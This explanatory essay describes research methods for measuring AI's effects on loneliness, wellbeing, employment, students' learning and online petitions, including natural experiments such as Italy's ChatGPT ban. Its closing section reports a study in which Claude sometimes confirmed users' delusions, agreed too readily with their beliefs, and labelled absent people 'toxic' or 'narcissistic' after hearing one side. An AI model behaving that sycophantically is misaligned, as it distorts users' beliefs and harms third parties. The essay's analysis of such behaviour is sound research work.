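
L_it = a_i + b × A_it + c_t + e_it

L_it is how lonely person i is at time t, and A_it is how much they use AI then. Everything about the person that stays the same, such as temperament or a difficult childhood, goes into a_i. Whatever affects everyone at that time, such as winter, goes into c_t, and e_it is everything else. The researchers want to know b, the effect of AI use. If they subtract one survey from the next, they get:

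change in L = b × (change in A) + (change in c) + (change in e)

The a_i drops out because it doesn't change over time. The researchers therefore don't need to measure temperament or childhood, or even think of them. Here is an invented example with two people.

| | Hours a week with AI | Loneliness score |
|---|---|---|
| Marta in March | 1 | 30 |
| Marta in September | 3 | 29 |
| Joe in March | 8 | 60 |
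| Joe in September | 6 | 61 |

In March, Joe spent 7 more hours with AI than Marta and scored 30 points higher on loneliness, so from a single survey, each hour would seem to add about 4 points. But Marta became slightly less lonely when she used AI more, and Joe became slightly lonelier when he used it less. Each person's own score was half a point lower for every extra hour of use.

The method fails when something changes both AI use and loneliness at the same time. Suppose a break-up makes someone 10 points lonelier, and they start spending 3 more hours a week with a chatbot that has no effect on their loneliness. The break-up is part of e_it, which subtraction doesn't remove. The model would wrongly attribute more than 3 points of loneliness to each extra weekly hour with the chatbot.

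Researchers can also use the order of events. They test whether AI use at one survey predicts loneliness at the next, after accounting for how lonely the person already was, and whether loneliness predicts later AI use. Both can be true, in which case each increases the other. But an earlier event isn't always the cause of a later one. Someone who learns in January that their partner will move out in March might start confiding in a chatbot in February and be lonely in April because the partner has left. Surveys several months apart will also miss brief changes, such as a bad week that drives someone to a chatbot.

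### A year of loneliness and chatbots

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed the same 2,149 adults in four Western countries four times over 12 months. They measured how much people used chatbots socially and measured loneliness in two ways, which produced different results.

On the first measure, a single question about emotional isolation, an increase in social chatbot use predicted an increase in loneliness. On the second, a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a later loss of connection.

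One possible reason is that the measures capture different things. Someone can play on a football team and have dinner with their family every week and still feel that nobody really knows them. If they began confiding in a chatbot late at night instead of in other people, that feeling might deepen even if they saw their team and family as often as before.

The broader measure is also more stable, according to Folk and Dunn. If a score barely changes in a year, there is little change for chatbot use to predict. But a stable score is better for predicting other things, because less of it is due to chance. If half of the variation in someone's answers to a single question reflects only their mood that day, the estimated effect of loneliness on later chatbot use will be about half its true size. The single question may therefore have been better at detecting an effect of chatbot use on loneliness,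 and the broader measure better at detecting an effect of loneliness on chatbot use.

The two answers may also differ less than they seem to. Suppose one estimate is 0.05 and another is 0.02, each with a standard error of 0.02. Only the first is statistically significant. But the difference between them is 0.03, with a standard error of about 0.028 if their errors are independent, so they could easily be estimates of the same effect.

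Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. They tested two measures in two directions, and four independent tests would produce at least one significant result 19% of the time even if AI use and loneliness were unrelated. But the French trial, which randomly assigned people to have personal conversations with AI, also found that these conversations increased loneliness. The two results are more convincing together than either is alone, because a break-up can't explain the trial's result and the awkwardness of chatting on a researcher's orders can't explain Folk and Dunn's.

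PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* points out that all the data came from the participants themselves. As in an experiment, though, they didn't have to judge how chatbots had affected them. They may have been wrong about how much they used chatbots, but an AI company can look that up.

### Six months with Claude

Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of the same people in September for *Wellbeing and AI use*, which it published on 2 December 2026. It asked about life satisfaction, relationships, how capable people felt and how well they knew their own minds, and matched their answers to their usage records.

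*Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the number of minutes, days and conversations on Claude.ai had almost no relationship with any of the four scores, even among the heaviest users. People who made more use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, were slightly more satisfied and felt slightly more capable. Well-being did correlate with "intentionality", or using AI on purpose rather than out of habit. The correlation was 0.36 with self-knowledge, 0.29 with relationships, 0.21 with capability and 0.17 with life satisfaction.

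A finding of "almost no relationship" is consistent with an effect like the one in the American trial, where Zhao and colleagues found that two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD. If half of a group uses AI heavily and is 0.10 SD lonelier as a result, the correlation between heavy use and loneliness is only 0.05. A correlation that small is easy to mistake for no relationship, and a slight tendency for happier people to use Claude more would hide it completely.

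The comparison also favours intentionality over the amount of use. Anthropic took the amount of use from its records, but it asked people about their intentionality in the same questionnaire as their well-being. Someone who tends to give cheerful answers will give them to both sets of questions, which creates a correlation even if using AI deliberately does nobody any good. Intentionality also overlaps with self-knowledge, since people who understand their own decisions will probably say that they use AI by choice, and this may be why the correlation with self-knowledge is the highest. These correlations also compare different people, so they have the weaknesses of a single survey.

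Capability was the only score that changed significantly between March and September, falling from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. Faisal reports a fall of 0.27 among 18- to 24-year-olds, three times as large. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), says the 0.27 refers to one question within the capability score, about building new skills and knowledge. It says scores on this question also fell among people aged 25 to 34, held roughly steady from 35 to 54 and rose slightly among those 55 and over.

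In interviews, a quarter of the youngest group said AI had made one of their skills worse, compared with 7% of people aged 45 and over. The skills most often reported as worse were writing code line by line and thinking independently. But people whose use of Claude rose over the six months felt slightly more capable.

These results don't have to conflict. Someone who starts an ambitious project may use Claude more and feel more capable because of the project, even if Claude is slowly weakening a particular skill. Or the young people may have blamed AI for feeling less capable when the cause was something else. Anthropic suggests that September may have played a part, since many of them start a course or a job then, and being new at something can make people feel less capable. Everyone in the study used Claude, so their changes between March and September couldn't be compared with those of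 non-users the same age.

People can also gain skills while feeling less able on their own. In *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 reports that four-fifths of those interviewed about skills said they had improved a skill or learned a new one, but 69% of the new skills involved relying on AI.

### Dropout, selection and who ran the study

Only 28% of the people surveyed in March answered again in September. Comparing each person with themselves removes stable differences between those who stayed and those who left, but it can't show how those who left changed. The average fall of 0.09 points comes from the 624 people who answered both times. If the other 1,568 had gained an average of 0.036 points, the whole group would have shown no change. If they had lost an average of 0.2 points, the group's average fall would have been 0.17, nearly twice the reported one. Both are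 plausible, because people who felt worse about themselves might not have wanted to answer more questions about it, or they might have been keener than others to talk about what AI was doing to them.

The result for young adults depends on even fewer people. Suppose 60 of the 624 were aged 18 to 24 and the changes in their scores had a standard deviation of 0.8. The 95% confidence interval around a fall of 0.27 would then run from about 0.07 to 0.47, without accounting for who dropped out.

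The study also has the same survivorship bias as Anthropic's interviews, because the company recruited active, paying users. About 70% of participants said life was going well or very well, which is close to the figure for the general public. But people who pay for an AI subscription are probably richer and better educated than average, and might have been more satisfied than the public even without it. The result is therefore compatible with a small harm, a small benefit or no effect. For the same reason, a Harvard-led study cited by Faisal is weak evidence that AI causes depression, although it found that daily AI users were 30% more likely than others to have moderate depression.

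Anthropic's records are more accurate than people's memories, but they cover only Claude. Someone who spent half as much time with Claude in September as before may have moved to ChatGPT and be using more AI overall.

A company that sells AI has an interest in finding that heavy use is harmless. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, noted the conflict of interest but told Al Jazeera that the findings matched his own observations, as Faisal reports. The capability result suggests that Anthropic didn't publish only good news. A more practical problem is that Anthropic wrote its own questions. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University, said it would have been "fairly easy" to use measures that psychologists had already validated. Other researchers could then have compared Claude's users with people in older studies, including non-users, whom this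 study lacks.

### What an hour a week is worth in Denmark

Tax and payroll records avoid several of these problems because they don't depend on people's opinions of AI, and people can't drop out by not responding. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) used such records in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* to check whether the time workers say AI saves them shows up in their pay or hours.

The researchers worked with Denmark's statistics office to survey people in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, including accounting, journalism, teaching and software development. About 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered the late-2024 round. The researchers linked each worker's answers to monthly records of their earnings, hours and occupation, then compared how these had changed since ChatGPT's launch for chatbot users and similar non-users.

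Most users reported a benefit, but usually a small one. In an earlier version of the study, up to 90% of users said AI saved them time, but the savings averaged only 2.8% of working hours (cited in Salvaggio, 2025, *Generative AI's Productivity Myth*). That is about an hour in a 37-hour week. But at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, paid for them and trained staff to use them, 19% of workers said they saved over an hour a day.

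None of this appeared in the records. By December 2024 the average effect on users' earnings and hours was close to zero, and the data rule out an effect larger than 2% in either direction. The result was the same for daily users and for those who reported large productivity gains.

Users may have overestimated the time they saved, as the developers in METR's first trial did. But the records can't show that they did, because an employee who saves an hour a week is usually still paid for the same hours. Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other tasks. If an employer passed on a tenth of a 3% gain, pay would rise by 0.3%, which this study is far too imprecise to detect. It can rule out that workers received the whole gain as higher pay. The rest may have gone to employers or customers, or made the working day more relaxed. Humlum and Vestergaard had company accounts only up to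 2022, so they couldn't check whether employers' revenue rose.

The comparison also measures the individual effect, not the total effect. If AI had cut the pay of every Danish accountant by 5%, users and non-users alike, the difference between them would still be zero.

Users were, however, more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation, often IT support or office work. Those who moved saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other employed people's, but there were too few of them to raise users' average earnings. Chatbots also may not have caused these moves, since someone who has decided to change career may take up chatbots as part of the same effort. Following the same people over time can't rule out that explanation.

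These records stop two years after ChatGPT's launch, when chatbots mostly answered questions and drafted text. They can't rule out larger effects from the AI agents that companies have adopted since.

### The jobs that young people didn't get

The longest-running evidence of harm to workers comes from the American payroll records that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. The records are from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. The panel follows firms, not individuals, and covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that were ADP clients continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could help with.

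They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and even in the most exposed group it grew by 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, when keeping pace with the others would have meant 110. The shortfall is therefore:

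1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 19%

The same calculation gave 15% with data up to July 2025. Earlier versions of the paper led with figures of 13% and 16%, which come from a different method. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

Young people's difficulty was getting hired. The rate at which young workers left jobs exposed to AI fell at least as much as in other jobs, so a wave of layoffs can't explain the gap. Young people's employment also fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and showed no such pattern where people mostly use it to help them do the tasks themselves.

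Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these as facts about employment, not as estimates of what AI caused. They tested several alternative explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in some other respect. The table shows how much employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed in the most exposed group relative to the least exposed.

| Allowing for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
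|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Adjusting for interest rates and remote work makes little difference, but adjusting for education removes half of the gap or more. Employers may need fewer new graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be good at exactly what graduates learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education hides part of AI's effect. The estimates in the last row are also very uncertain. For the firms followed since 2018, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −19 to +3 points, so the data are compatible with no remaining gap and with one as large as the original. The researchers did find a similar gap among jobs that don't require a degree, which education can't easily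 explain.

Exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. By November 2022 the exposed ones were back to roughly their earlier position, so the later fall doesn't look like a return to normal. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, which is another reason for caution. ADP's clients tend to be large, and the sample overrepresents exposed occupations.

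The 19% could also count some people twice. Suppose 100 young workers would have been in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, but AI causes 10 of the first group to take other jobs instead. Exposed jobs now have 90 young workers and other jobs have 110, a gap of 18%, although everyone has work. If this had happened on a large scale, young people's employment in less exposed jobs should have grown unusually fast, but it grew about as fast as older workers' did.

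The most direct challenge comes from Danish records, in which Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among young workers in exposed occupations. The decline was no steeper at firms that had adopted chatbots than at firms that hadn't. If AI were directly replacing junior staff, the adopters should have cut back more.

That counts against the simplest account of how AI reduces hiring, but AI could still reduce it in other ways. A firm that hasn't adopted chatbots may put off hiring because it expects to adopt them, or may lose business to a competitor that already has. In either case, firms without AI would also hire fewer young people, and the comparison would miss the effect. The Danish data also end 18 months earlier than the American data, and the American gap has kept growing. On present evidence, AI plausibly caused part of the decline, but nobody can say how much.

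Whatever the cause, asking users would not have revealed the decline. Suppose AI leads a firm to hire eight junior programmers instead of ten. The eight may all say, correctly, that AI helps them learn the job. The two who would otherwise have been hired have no experience of using AI in that job, and may even report that ChatGPT was a great help with the application. Users can also miss a benefit, as when someone gets a job because AI made it cheap enough for a firm to expand, but doesn't know that AI had anything to do with it. Payroll records can show that two jobs are missing, but even the firm could not say which two applicants would have got them.

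## Natural experiments

In 2023, Italy's data protection authority cut the country off from ChatGPT for four weeks because of worries about privacy, which no researcher could have done. Economists call this a natural experiment, an event that changes things for some groups and not others, for reasons unrelated to the outcome researchers want to study. Like an experiment that randomises whole towns, a natural experiment can capture effects on people who never use the technology.

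### Two towns

Suppose a chatbot becomes available in one town but not in a similar town nearby. Researchers measure the average loneliness of all residents in both towns before and after.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town with the chatbot | 20 | 24 | +4 |
| Town without it | 21 | 23 | +2 |

Loneliness rose in both towns, so something besides the chatbot was making people lonelier. If that would have added 2 points in the first town as well, the chatbot accounts for the other 2. This method is *difference-in-differences*:

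(24 − 20) − (23 − 21) = 2

Looking only at the first town would have given 4 points, and comparing the towns only afterwards would have given 1.

The averages cover everyone, so the estimate includes spillovers within the town. Suppose half of the first town's residents use the chatbot, and afterwards users average 23 and non-users 25. Without the chatbot, both groups would have averaged 22. Comparing users with non-users would suggest that the chatbot makes people 2 points less lonely, although it has made both groups lonelier. Non-users might fare worse because their friends now talk to the chatbot instead of ringing them.

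The method assumes that the two towns would have changed by the same amount without the chatbot, which researchers call *parallel trends*. Nobody can observe this, but researchers can check whether the towns changed at the same rate in earlier years. If loneliness had been rising by 2 points a year in both towns, the assumption looks reasonable. If it had gone from 12 to 16 to 20 in the first town, it was already heading for 24 without the chatbot. Researchers also run placebo tests, in which they repeat the calculation for a date when nothing happened, as Ibrahim and Zaki did with Reddit. The result should be close to zero.

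Similar starting points help too. Suppose the first town had gone from 40 to 44. The estimate would still be 2 if both towns would otherwise have gained the same number of points, but only 0.2 if they would have gained the same percentage.

Two towns are also too few. A factory closure or a popular new café can shift one town's average. If such local events typically move a town's average by 1 point a year, the estimate has a standard error of about 1.4 points, however many residents answer. A 2-point result could easily be chance. With 50 towns on each side, the standard error falls to 0.2 points.

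### Facebook arrives on campus

*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compares hundreds of colleges. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until September 2006, when it opened to the general public. Until then, students could join only with an email address from a college that had access. By September 2005, about 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile.

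The researchers collected the dates Facebook launched at 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of its front page. They combined these with more than 430,000 answers to a national student health survey from 2000 to 2008, and compared changes in mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes at colleges still waiting for it.

Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 SD (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.15). This is equivalent to an estimated 2-percentage-point rise in the share of students with depression, from 25% to 27%.

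The survey didn't record who used Facebook, so the estimate combines the effects on students who joined and students who didn't, including any effects they had on one another. Braghieri and colleagues think most of the harm fell on users. If it had all fallen on the roughly 15% of students who hadn't joined, their mental health would have had to worsen by 0.57 SD, which is implausible.

One student's account could not have shown this effect. If Facebook caused some cases of depression and prevented none, 25 of every 27 students who were depressed after it arrived would have been depressed anyway, and nothing distinguished them from the other two. The evidence suggests that Facebook did harm by encouraging students to compare themselves unfavourably with their peers. A student who did this might well blame their own dull social life rather than the site. Meanwhile, nearly three-quarters of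 users were logging in every day.

Survey answers from before Facebook arrived showed no sign that mental health was already diverging between the colleges. But Facebook reached elite universities first and community colleges last. Eckles (2023), who has worked for Facebook and Twitter, points out in *thefacebook and mental health trends* that students in the earliest group already had worse mental health than those in the last group, by about as much as the estimated effect. Groups that differ this much may have followed different trends even without Facebook. Leaving out the earliest group cuts the estimate to 0.059 SD, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

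Braghieri and colleagues replied that these students had had Facebook the longest and may have been the most vulnerable, so dropping them could hide part of a real effect. Eckles answered that greater vulnerability would be more reason to doubt that their mental health would have followed the same path as everyone else's. Braghieri and colleagues also compared students at the same college who had had Facebook for different lengths of time, which avoids this problem, and found more harm with longer exposure.

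Their result concerns one outcome and an early version of Facebook. They warn that it doesn't show that social media makes people worse off overall.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's ban on ChatGPT lasted until 28 April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. Two teams studied the ban's effect on programmers using data from GitHub, a site where people store and share code. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covers the first four working days of the ban. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole ban, the eight weeks before it and the four weeks after.

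| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Overall output during the ban | No significant change | 6.4% lower |
| Output of less experienced programmers | Higher | Lower |

Kreitmeir and Raschky found that during the ChatGPT ban, less experienced Italian programmers became about 2 percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day, up from a typical 23%. ChatGPT may have been giving them faulty code that took time to fix, or simply distracting them. Bonabi and colleagues, however, concluded that less experienced programmers had gained the most from ChatGPT, and found that Italians took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban.

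The longer study has an advantage because software takes weeks to plan, write and test. Results from only a few days of data can also depend on what researchers count. An earlier version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that Italians released less new software in the first two working days.

In the longer study, Bonabi and colleagues report that knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, rose by 9.6% once the ban ended. They measured this against the weeks before the ban, when Italians also had ChatGPT, so some of the rise may come from work that people had put off or from something unrelated to ChatGPT.

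Many Italians could also get round the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden jump in searches for virtual private networks and in the use of Tor, both of which hide a user's location. GitHub's AI assistant Copilot and the chatbots Claude and Bard still worked. The ban's measured effect may therefore be smaller than the effect of losing AI altogether, though Bonabi and colleagues argue that workarounds made little difference to their results. Four weeks is also too short for a slow loss or gain of skills to appear.

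### Homework that a chatbot can do

ChatGPT became available almost everywhere when it was released in November 2022, but it could do some tasks much more easily than others. Researchers can therefore compare tasks instead of towns, as the payroll study compared occupations.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot within seconds. Other problems require the student to read and move a graph on the screen, which was much harder to hand over to a chatbot. If students were using AI to skip the work, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to graph problems.

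It fell by 27% among college students in less than three years, by 31% among high school students, and by 9% among middle school students. The researchers detected no change among 10- and 11-year-olds, who probably work under closer supervision.

The next analysis covers a placement test that decides which maths course new college students can take. Some students sit it under supervision and others at home. The table shows how results on word problems changed relative to graph problems.

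| | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Time per question | No change | −12% |
| Odds of a correct answer | −25% | +85% |

A 25% fall in the odds lowers a 60% chance of answering a word problem correctly to about 53%. Someone who looked only at the unsupervised scores would have thought students were getting better at word problems.

Asking students wouldn't have settled the matter either. In surveys that Rismanchian and colleagues cite, high school students reported cheating about as often as they had before ChatGPT.

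The evidence that students spend less time on homework is stronger than the evidence that they learn less. The 25% comes from only 6,698 answers, and its confidence interval runs from 2% to 44%. The researchers couldn't see who used AI, and the homework and test records come from different groups of students. The researchers argue that no other explanation they can identify fits the whole pattern, but two separate causes together might. Students at home could be copying answers from a chatbot, while a general decline in reading skills makes word problems harder for everyone. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

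Course grades would be a less reliable outcome for this kind of study because instructors have changed their policies and grading since ChatGPT's release. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) notes these changes in comparing courses by how much of the students' work AI could do.

### Better petitions with no more support

In 2023 the petition site Change.org introduced a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. It launched fully in the United States, Britain and Canada 11 weeks before it reached Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used the delay to measure the tool's effect, drawing on a collection of 1.5 million petitions.

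The typical petition grew by 54 words, or 49%, and petitions became 23% more similar to one another. Independent readers found petitions written with access to the tool more persuasive and better written. But petitions were no more likely to reach ten signatures, and the share that got a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points (confidence interval: −6.4 to +1.3).

A writer who compared the tool's draft with their own would often have been right to prefer it, but they couldn't tell that petitions overall were attracting no more support than before. Perhaps support didn't rise because readers care about the cause and not the wording, or because they lose interest when petitions sound alike. Or readers may have time for only a limited number of petitions, in which case a writer who was the only one with the tool would have gained support at other writers' expense.

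Writers in all four countries could already use ordinary chatbots, so the study measures what a built-in tool added. Australia was the only comparison country in the main analysis, so an event there could have distorted the result. The results were similar when the researchers also used New Zealand and India for comparison.

### Losing a model for days or hours

On 12 June 2026, a US government directive forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, three days after its release. The model stayed unavailable for 19 days. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 programmers who had used it and compared them with 8,908 who used an older model, Opus 4.8, and had never used Fable 5.

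Hua measured how often a project accepted a proposed change to its code within a week. The rate was 1.4 percentage points higher when programmers had Fable 5, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. A placebo comparison between two periods without Fable 5 found a difference of −2.6 points, so chance alone could account for the 1.4-point difference.

Fable 5 may still have saved some of these programmers time. Projects had accepted 93% of their changes even before its release, which left little room for the acceptance rate to rise. In a sample that Hua checked, the programmers had approved 95% of their own accepted changes. A programmer might accept a change whether it took four hours or, with Fable 5, two. Most of the programmers also moved straight to Opus 4.8, so the study compares a new model with a slightly older one and can't show what they would have lost without AI.

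Outages are even shorter, but they come without warning and suit studies of outcomes that change within minutes. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that stock trading fell during ChatGPT outages, especially in companies that had just been in the news. They also concluded that AI-assisted trading makes share prices reflect companies' prospects better in the long run. That would benefit even investors who have never used a chatbot.

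Investors who rely on the same chatbot may make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 investors each misjudge a purchase by $100. If their errors are independent, some buy too much and others too little, and the total error is typically about $3,000. If they all err in the same direction, the total is $100,000. Xiaoxue He used ChatGPT outages to look for this effect in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* and found that AI turns individual errors into a risk for the whole market. An investor who checked only their own account would see neither this harm nor the benefit of better prices.

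*Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that hedge funds using generative AI earned 3 to 5 percentage points a year more than those that didn't, after adjusting for risk. It used outages to check that AI was responsible. Other kinds of fund gained nothing. But when one fund beats the market, other investors must do worse than the market, so these returns don't show that investors as a whole became richer.

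### Why these comparisons are getting harder

Facebook opened to colleges in stages and took two and a half years to open to everyone, so researchers could compare colleges that had it with colleges that didn't yet. ChatGPT had over a million users in its first week. When a technology arrives nearly everywhere at once, researchers can't make that kind of comparison.

According to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, four major AI apps had 51 days of serious disruption in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier. Claude accounted for 39 of them. Researchers therefore have many more outages to study, but someone who loses Claude for an afternoon can switch to ChatGPT, whereas Facebook had few close substitutes in 2004.

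Unexposed groups are also disappearing. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tested whether new models helped AI users more than non-users at one company, but after a release in early 2026, only 36 developers had even one month without recorded AI use. Like the comparison of Danish workers' pay, this comparison misses anything that affects users and non-users equally, such as having more AI-written code to review.

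Spillovers between groups cause a similar error. Suppose the chatbot in the first town raised loneliness by 3 points there and by 1 point in the second town, because residents of the second town had friends in the first. The researchers would subtract the spillover and report an increase of 2 points, understating the harm in the first town and missing the harm in the second.

Even the "before" period may not be free of AI. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) studies how Google's AI-written answers affected discussion on Reddit. Google introduced these answers in the US in May 2024 and abroad in August. Using May instead of August as the start date gives a smaller estimated rise in comments.

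### Collecting data before the next event

Researchers have already missed useful natural experiments. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. Some users said they had lost a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and OpenAI temporarily brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) later found no published study that had tested the claims behind the protests. If researchers had already been measuring loneliness weekly among GPT-4o users and non-users, they could have seen whether it rose after the switch, and whether it fell again as people found other company.

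The most informative events would last a long time, be hard to get round, and differ from place to place. For example, school districts might ban chatbots starting in different school terms, and researchers could compare students' later results in supervised exams. If a law barred under-18s from companion apps, researchers could compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds. A ban that covered only one app, or only school computers, would be much less informative.

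Employers can create such events when they change their rules in stages. *When Less Is More* (2026) studies a firm that cut its target for employees' AI use from 200 queries to 100, at different times in different branches. Neither a branch's characteristics nor its earlier AI use predicted when the change came, which makes it more likely that the branches would have followed similar trends without it.

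To use an event like this, researchers need several rounds of data from before it happens, because a single round can't show whether the groups were already diverging. They should survey non-users as well as users, ask about every AI tool a person uses, and record where people live and the date of each answer. They should also measure something that AI is unlikely to affect, as a placebo. To study loneliness, they need to ask the same questions each time and ideally question friends and relatives too. For jobs or exam results, official records may go back far enough, but someone still has to record which schools or employers allowed AI, and when.

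## Usage records held by AI companies

AI companies have records of what users type, what the chatbot replies and which replies users rate. By analysing millions of conversations, a company can find out things that no individual user could, such as how often its chatbot agrees with a delusion, whether that is becoming more common, and which topics or users it involves most.

A company's usage records don't show what happens after a user closes the app. Suppose two people talk to a chatbot about their loneliness every night for a month, and then both stop. One stopped because they had made a friend and the other because they had given up on everything, but their usage records look the same. The company also has no records of people who don't use its chatbot, and can't see how its users would have fared without it.

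Trends in usage records are also hard to interpret. If conversations about loneliness rise from 1% of the total to 2% in a year, users may have become lonelier, more lonely people may have joined, the same lonely users may be talking more often, or programmers may have moved to another company's product, shrinking the total.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched Anthropic's records for conversations that might weaken people's control over their lives. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions go against their values.

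A transcript seldom shows whether a conversation distorted someone's beliefs, values or actions. If someone asks Claude whether their partner is manipulative and Claude says yes, Claude may be right. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning that the conversation was of a kind that could cause such distortion. They counted disempowerment as actual only if the conversation contained signs of it, such as a user regretting a message Claude had drafted.

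The researchers took 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer app during one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of disempowerment potential. It also rated four factors that might make disempowerment more likely, including whether the user was emotionally attached to Claude or in a crisis. If the potential was moderate or severe, Opus also checked for signs of actual disempowerment. It then described the behaviour in each conversation, and software grouped similar descriptions and summarised each group. This let the researchers study common patterns without reading anyone's conversation.

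The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Potential to distort | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user relies on Claude to decide what is right | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

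If everyone faced the same risk, a person who had one conversation a day with Claude would go three and a half years, on average, before it severely distorted their view of reality or risked doing so. But the risk depends heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those about health. The figure was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of conversations. A programmer who has never seen Claude distort anyone's view of reality and a person who asks it about their marriage every evening could therefore give different accounts of it that are both accurate.

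Signs of actual disempowerment were rarer. The researchers found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, of actual action distortion in 0.018%, and of actual value distortion in none. That is roughly one conversation with actual reality distortion for every ten that the table lists as having moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, and one with actual action distortion for every fifty with the same potential to distort actions. In a group of about 50 cases, people had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories or other falsehoods. Most still held these beliefs, and some had ended relationships or lost money because of them.

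Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to the conversation to say so. Classifier errors could also make the figures too high or too low. When the researchers checked the classifier, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test, since a program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases.

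The scale also doesn't measure benefits. A conversation in which Claude talks someone out of a delusion gets the same rating, "none", as one about how to boil an egg. The study therefore can't show whether Claude makes people's beliefs more or less accurate on balance. It also can't show what the same people would have done without Claude. Someone who regrets sending a message Claude drafted might otherwise have written and sent a crueller one.

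Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the rate they found, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort reality. They expect rates to differ substantially between chatbots. They also analysed each conversation separately, so the 76,000 conversations could involve 76,000 people, or far fewer who each had several.

Claude most often distorted reality by agreeing too readily with what users already believed, and the most common subject was what someone else was thinking or feeling. In some conversations Claude called people "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's side. Those people may lose a friend or a partner as a result, but they appear in Anthropic's records only as the user describes them.

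### A rise that could have several causes

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied the trend using conversations that users had rated. When a user gives a reply a thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic receives the whole conversation and keeps it for longer. The researchers classified more than 500,000 of these conversations from late 2024 to late 2025.

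The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. A shift towards personal topics explains some of the rise, but the share also rose within the riskiest topics. Anthropic had released two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, shortly before the sharp increase. They probably weren't the whole cause, because the share climbed over several months instead of jumping when they came out. Users may also have grown more comfortable telling Claude about their troubles.

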